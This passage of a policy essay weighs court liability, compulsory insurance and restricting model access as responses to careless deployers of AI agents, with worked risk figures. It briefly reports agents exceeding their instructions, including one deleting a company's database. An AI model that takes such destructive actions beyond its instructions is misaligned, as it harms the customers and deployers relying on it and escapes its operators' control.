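Courts can give permissive deployers a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause others. A Canadian tribunal moved in this direction in 2024 when it rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites that case and argues that, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published, a deployer now "knows or ought to know" that such harm can occur. If courts agree, a founder whose agent deletes customers' data will find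 it harder to argue that the accident was unforeseeable.

Liability gives deployers too little reason to take precautions if they cannot pay for the harm they might cause. Suppose the startup's agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million in harm to the clinics and their patients, and precautions costing $100,000 a year would reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent. The precautions would prevent an average of $450,000 in harm a year. But if the startup has only $1 million to lose, they would save it an average of just $9,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy them. It would still have reason to take an equally effective precaution that cost $5,000 a year.

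Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. The hobbyist is an even clearer case, with few assets and perhaps no traceable connection to the damage.

Compulsory insurance could correct the startup's incentives. If an insurer charged the expected cost of the harm, full cover would cost $500,000 a year without the precautions and $50,000 with them, so the startup would save money by taking them. If it could not afford even the lower price, it would have to stop using the agent this way. The startup would not buy the cover voluntarily, because it would spend $150,000 on insurance and precautions to avoid an average loss of $10,000.

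Insurance as a safeguard depends on the insurer knowing how a startup runs its agents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) notes that insurance can also make customers less careful, since somebody else pays for their accidents. Insurers can counter this by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more and leaving them with part of the loss. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to comply only superficially. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends requiring a few major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks. That requirement would not directly apply to a startup or a hobbyist.

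A higher standard of care for some agents could push work towards permissive deployers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that if the law requires more care from specialised agents, large companies may stop building them and leave the work to companies with fewer resources, whose agents are less safe. Those companies may also be unable to pay court-awarded damages.

### What insurance covers now

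Trout and colleagues found that most insurance for agents' mistakes is currently "silent coverage", provided unintentionally by cyber, professional and general liability policies that neither include nor exclude AI explicitly. An insurer that hasn't priced the risk gives its customers no discount for supervising agents well. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing agents.

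That accidental cover is now shrinking. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, thinks insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the wording of their cyber policies (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). One difficulty is whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker. When a company's own agent deletes its database, there may be no attacker. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses PocketOS to illustrate this uncertainty.

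A single company may need several insurance policies to cover AI losses. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM identified four AI losses that fall under different kinds of cover: payment fraud using a deepfake, a data breach, a faulty output that harms somebody else, and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton points out in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) that the two firms did not specify which policy would pay for each loss.

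Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL do offer specialised cover for risks such as a model performing badly or giving false information. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Harbor's service could suit the founders, who have no security staff, but they would have to accept the supervision they have so far avoided.

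Insurance exclusions do little to restrain a deployer that can't pay damages. The startup could keep running its agent without cover, leaving the clinics to bear most of any loss. But the clinics could refuse to share their records until the startup showed them an insurance policy. *Delegation Rights* suggests that high-risk agent providers might have to buy insurance or post a bond before being certified. Either requirement could reach a permissive deployer who wants access to somebody else's system, though neither would stop an agent that breaks in.

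### Resilience or restriction

Governments could try to keep dangerous models away from permissive deployers, or they could prepare society for the harm those deployers may cause. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue for preparation, which they call resilience. They are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, but backups, delayed deletion and hardened networks also protect against careless deployers.

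They think restriction is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known and competitors can match a leading model within months. To maintain control, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps license access to hosted ones, and a cheaper way of training models could still defeat these controls.

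Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that finds security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them, yet they became a standard part of defence. Defenders had an advantage because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites.

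The best reply to Kapoor and Narayanan's case for resilience comes from their own account of slow diffusion. If hospitals and schools take years to adopt useful AI, they will probably take years to adopt better defences, while a hobbyist can download a new model in an afternoon. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in resilience. Resilience also assumes that society can recover, as when a hosting company restores a database, but deaths from an engineered disease cannot be reversed.

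The case for restricting access is strongest when one failure could be irreversible, because safety then depends on the least careful person with access. Suppose 100,000 people have a model that could cause such a disaster, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in any year. The total risk is about 10 per cent a year. Defences that stop nine disasters in ten would reduce it to about 1 per cent a year, which still adds up to 18 per cent over 20 years. Limiting the model to 100 people with the same individual odds would reduce the 20-year risk to 0.2 per cent, even without those defences.

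Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. A developer that waits can still publish later, so an unnecessary delay is easier to correct than a mistaken release.

Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that the restriction won't last 20 years. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. If the restriction in the example held for six months before 100,000 people obtained an equivalent model, the 20-year risk with the same defences would fall only from 18.1 to 17.7 per cent.

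The delay matters far more if defenders use it. If they spent those six months improving their defences to stop 99 disasters in 100 instead of 90, the 20-year risk would fall to about 2 per cent. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. But a government can't count on such a large improvement in six months, especially if schools and hospitals have to make the changes. If it expects the defences to take longer and the possible harm is irreversible, it has a stronger reason to restrict a model before anyone publishes the weights.
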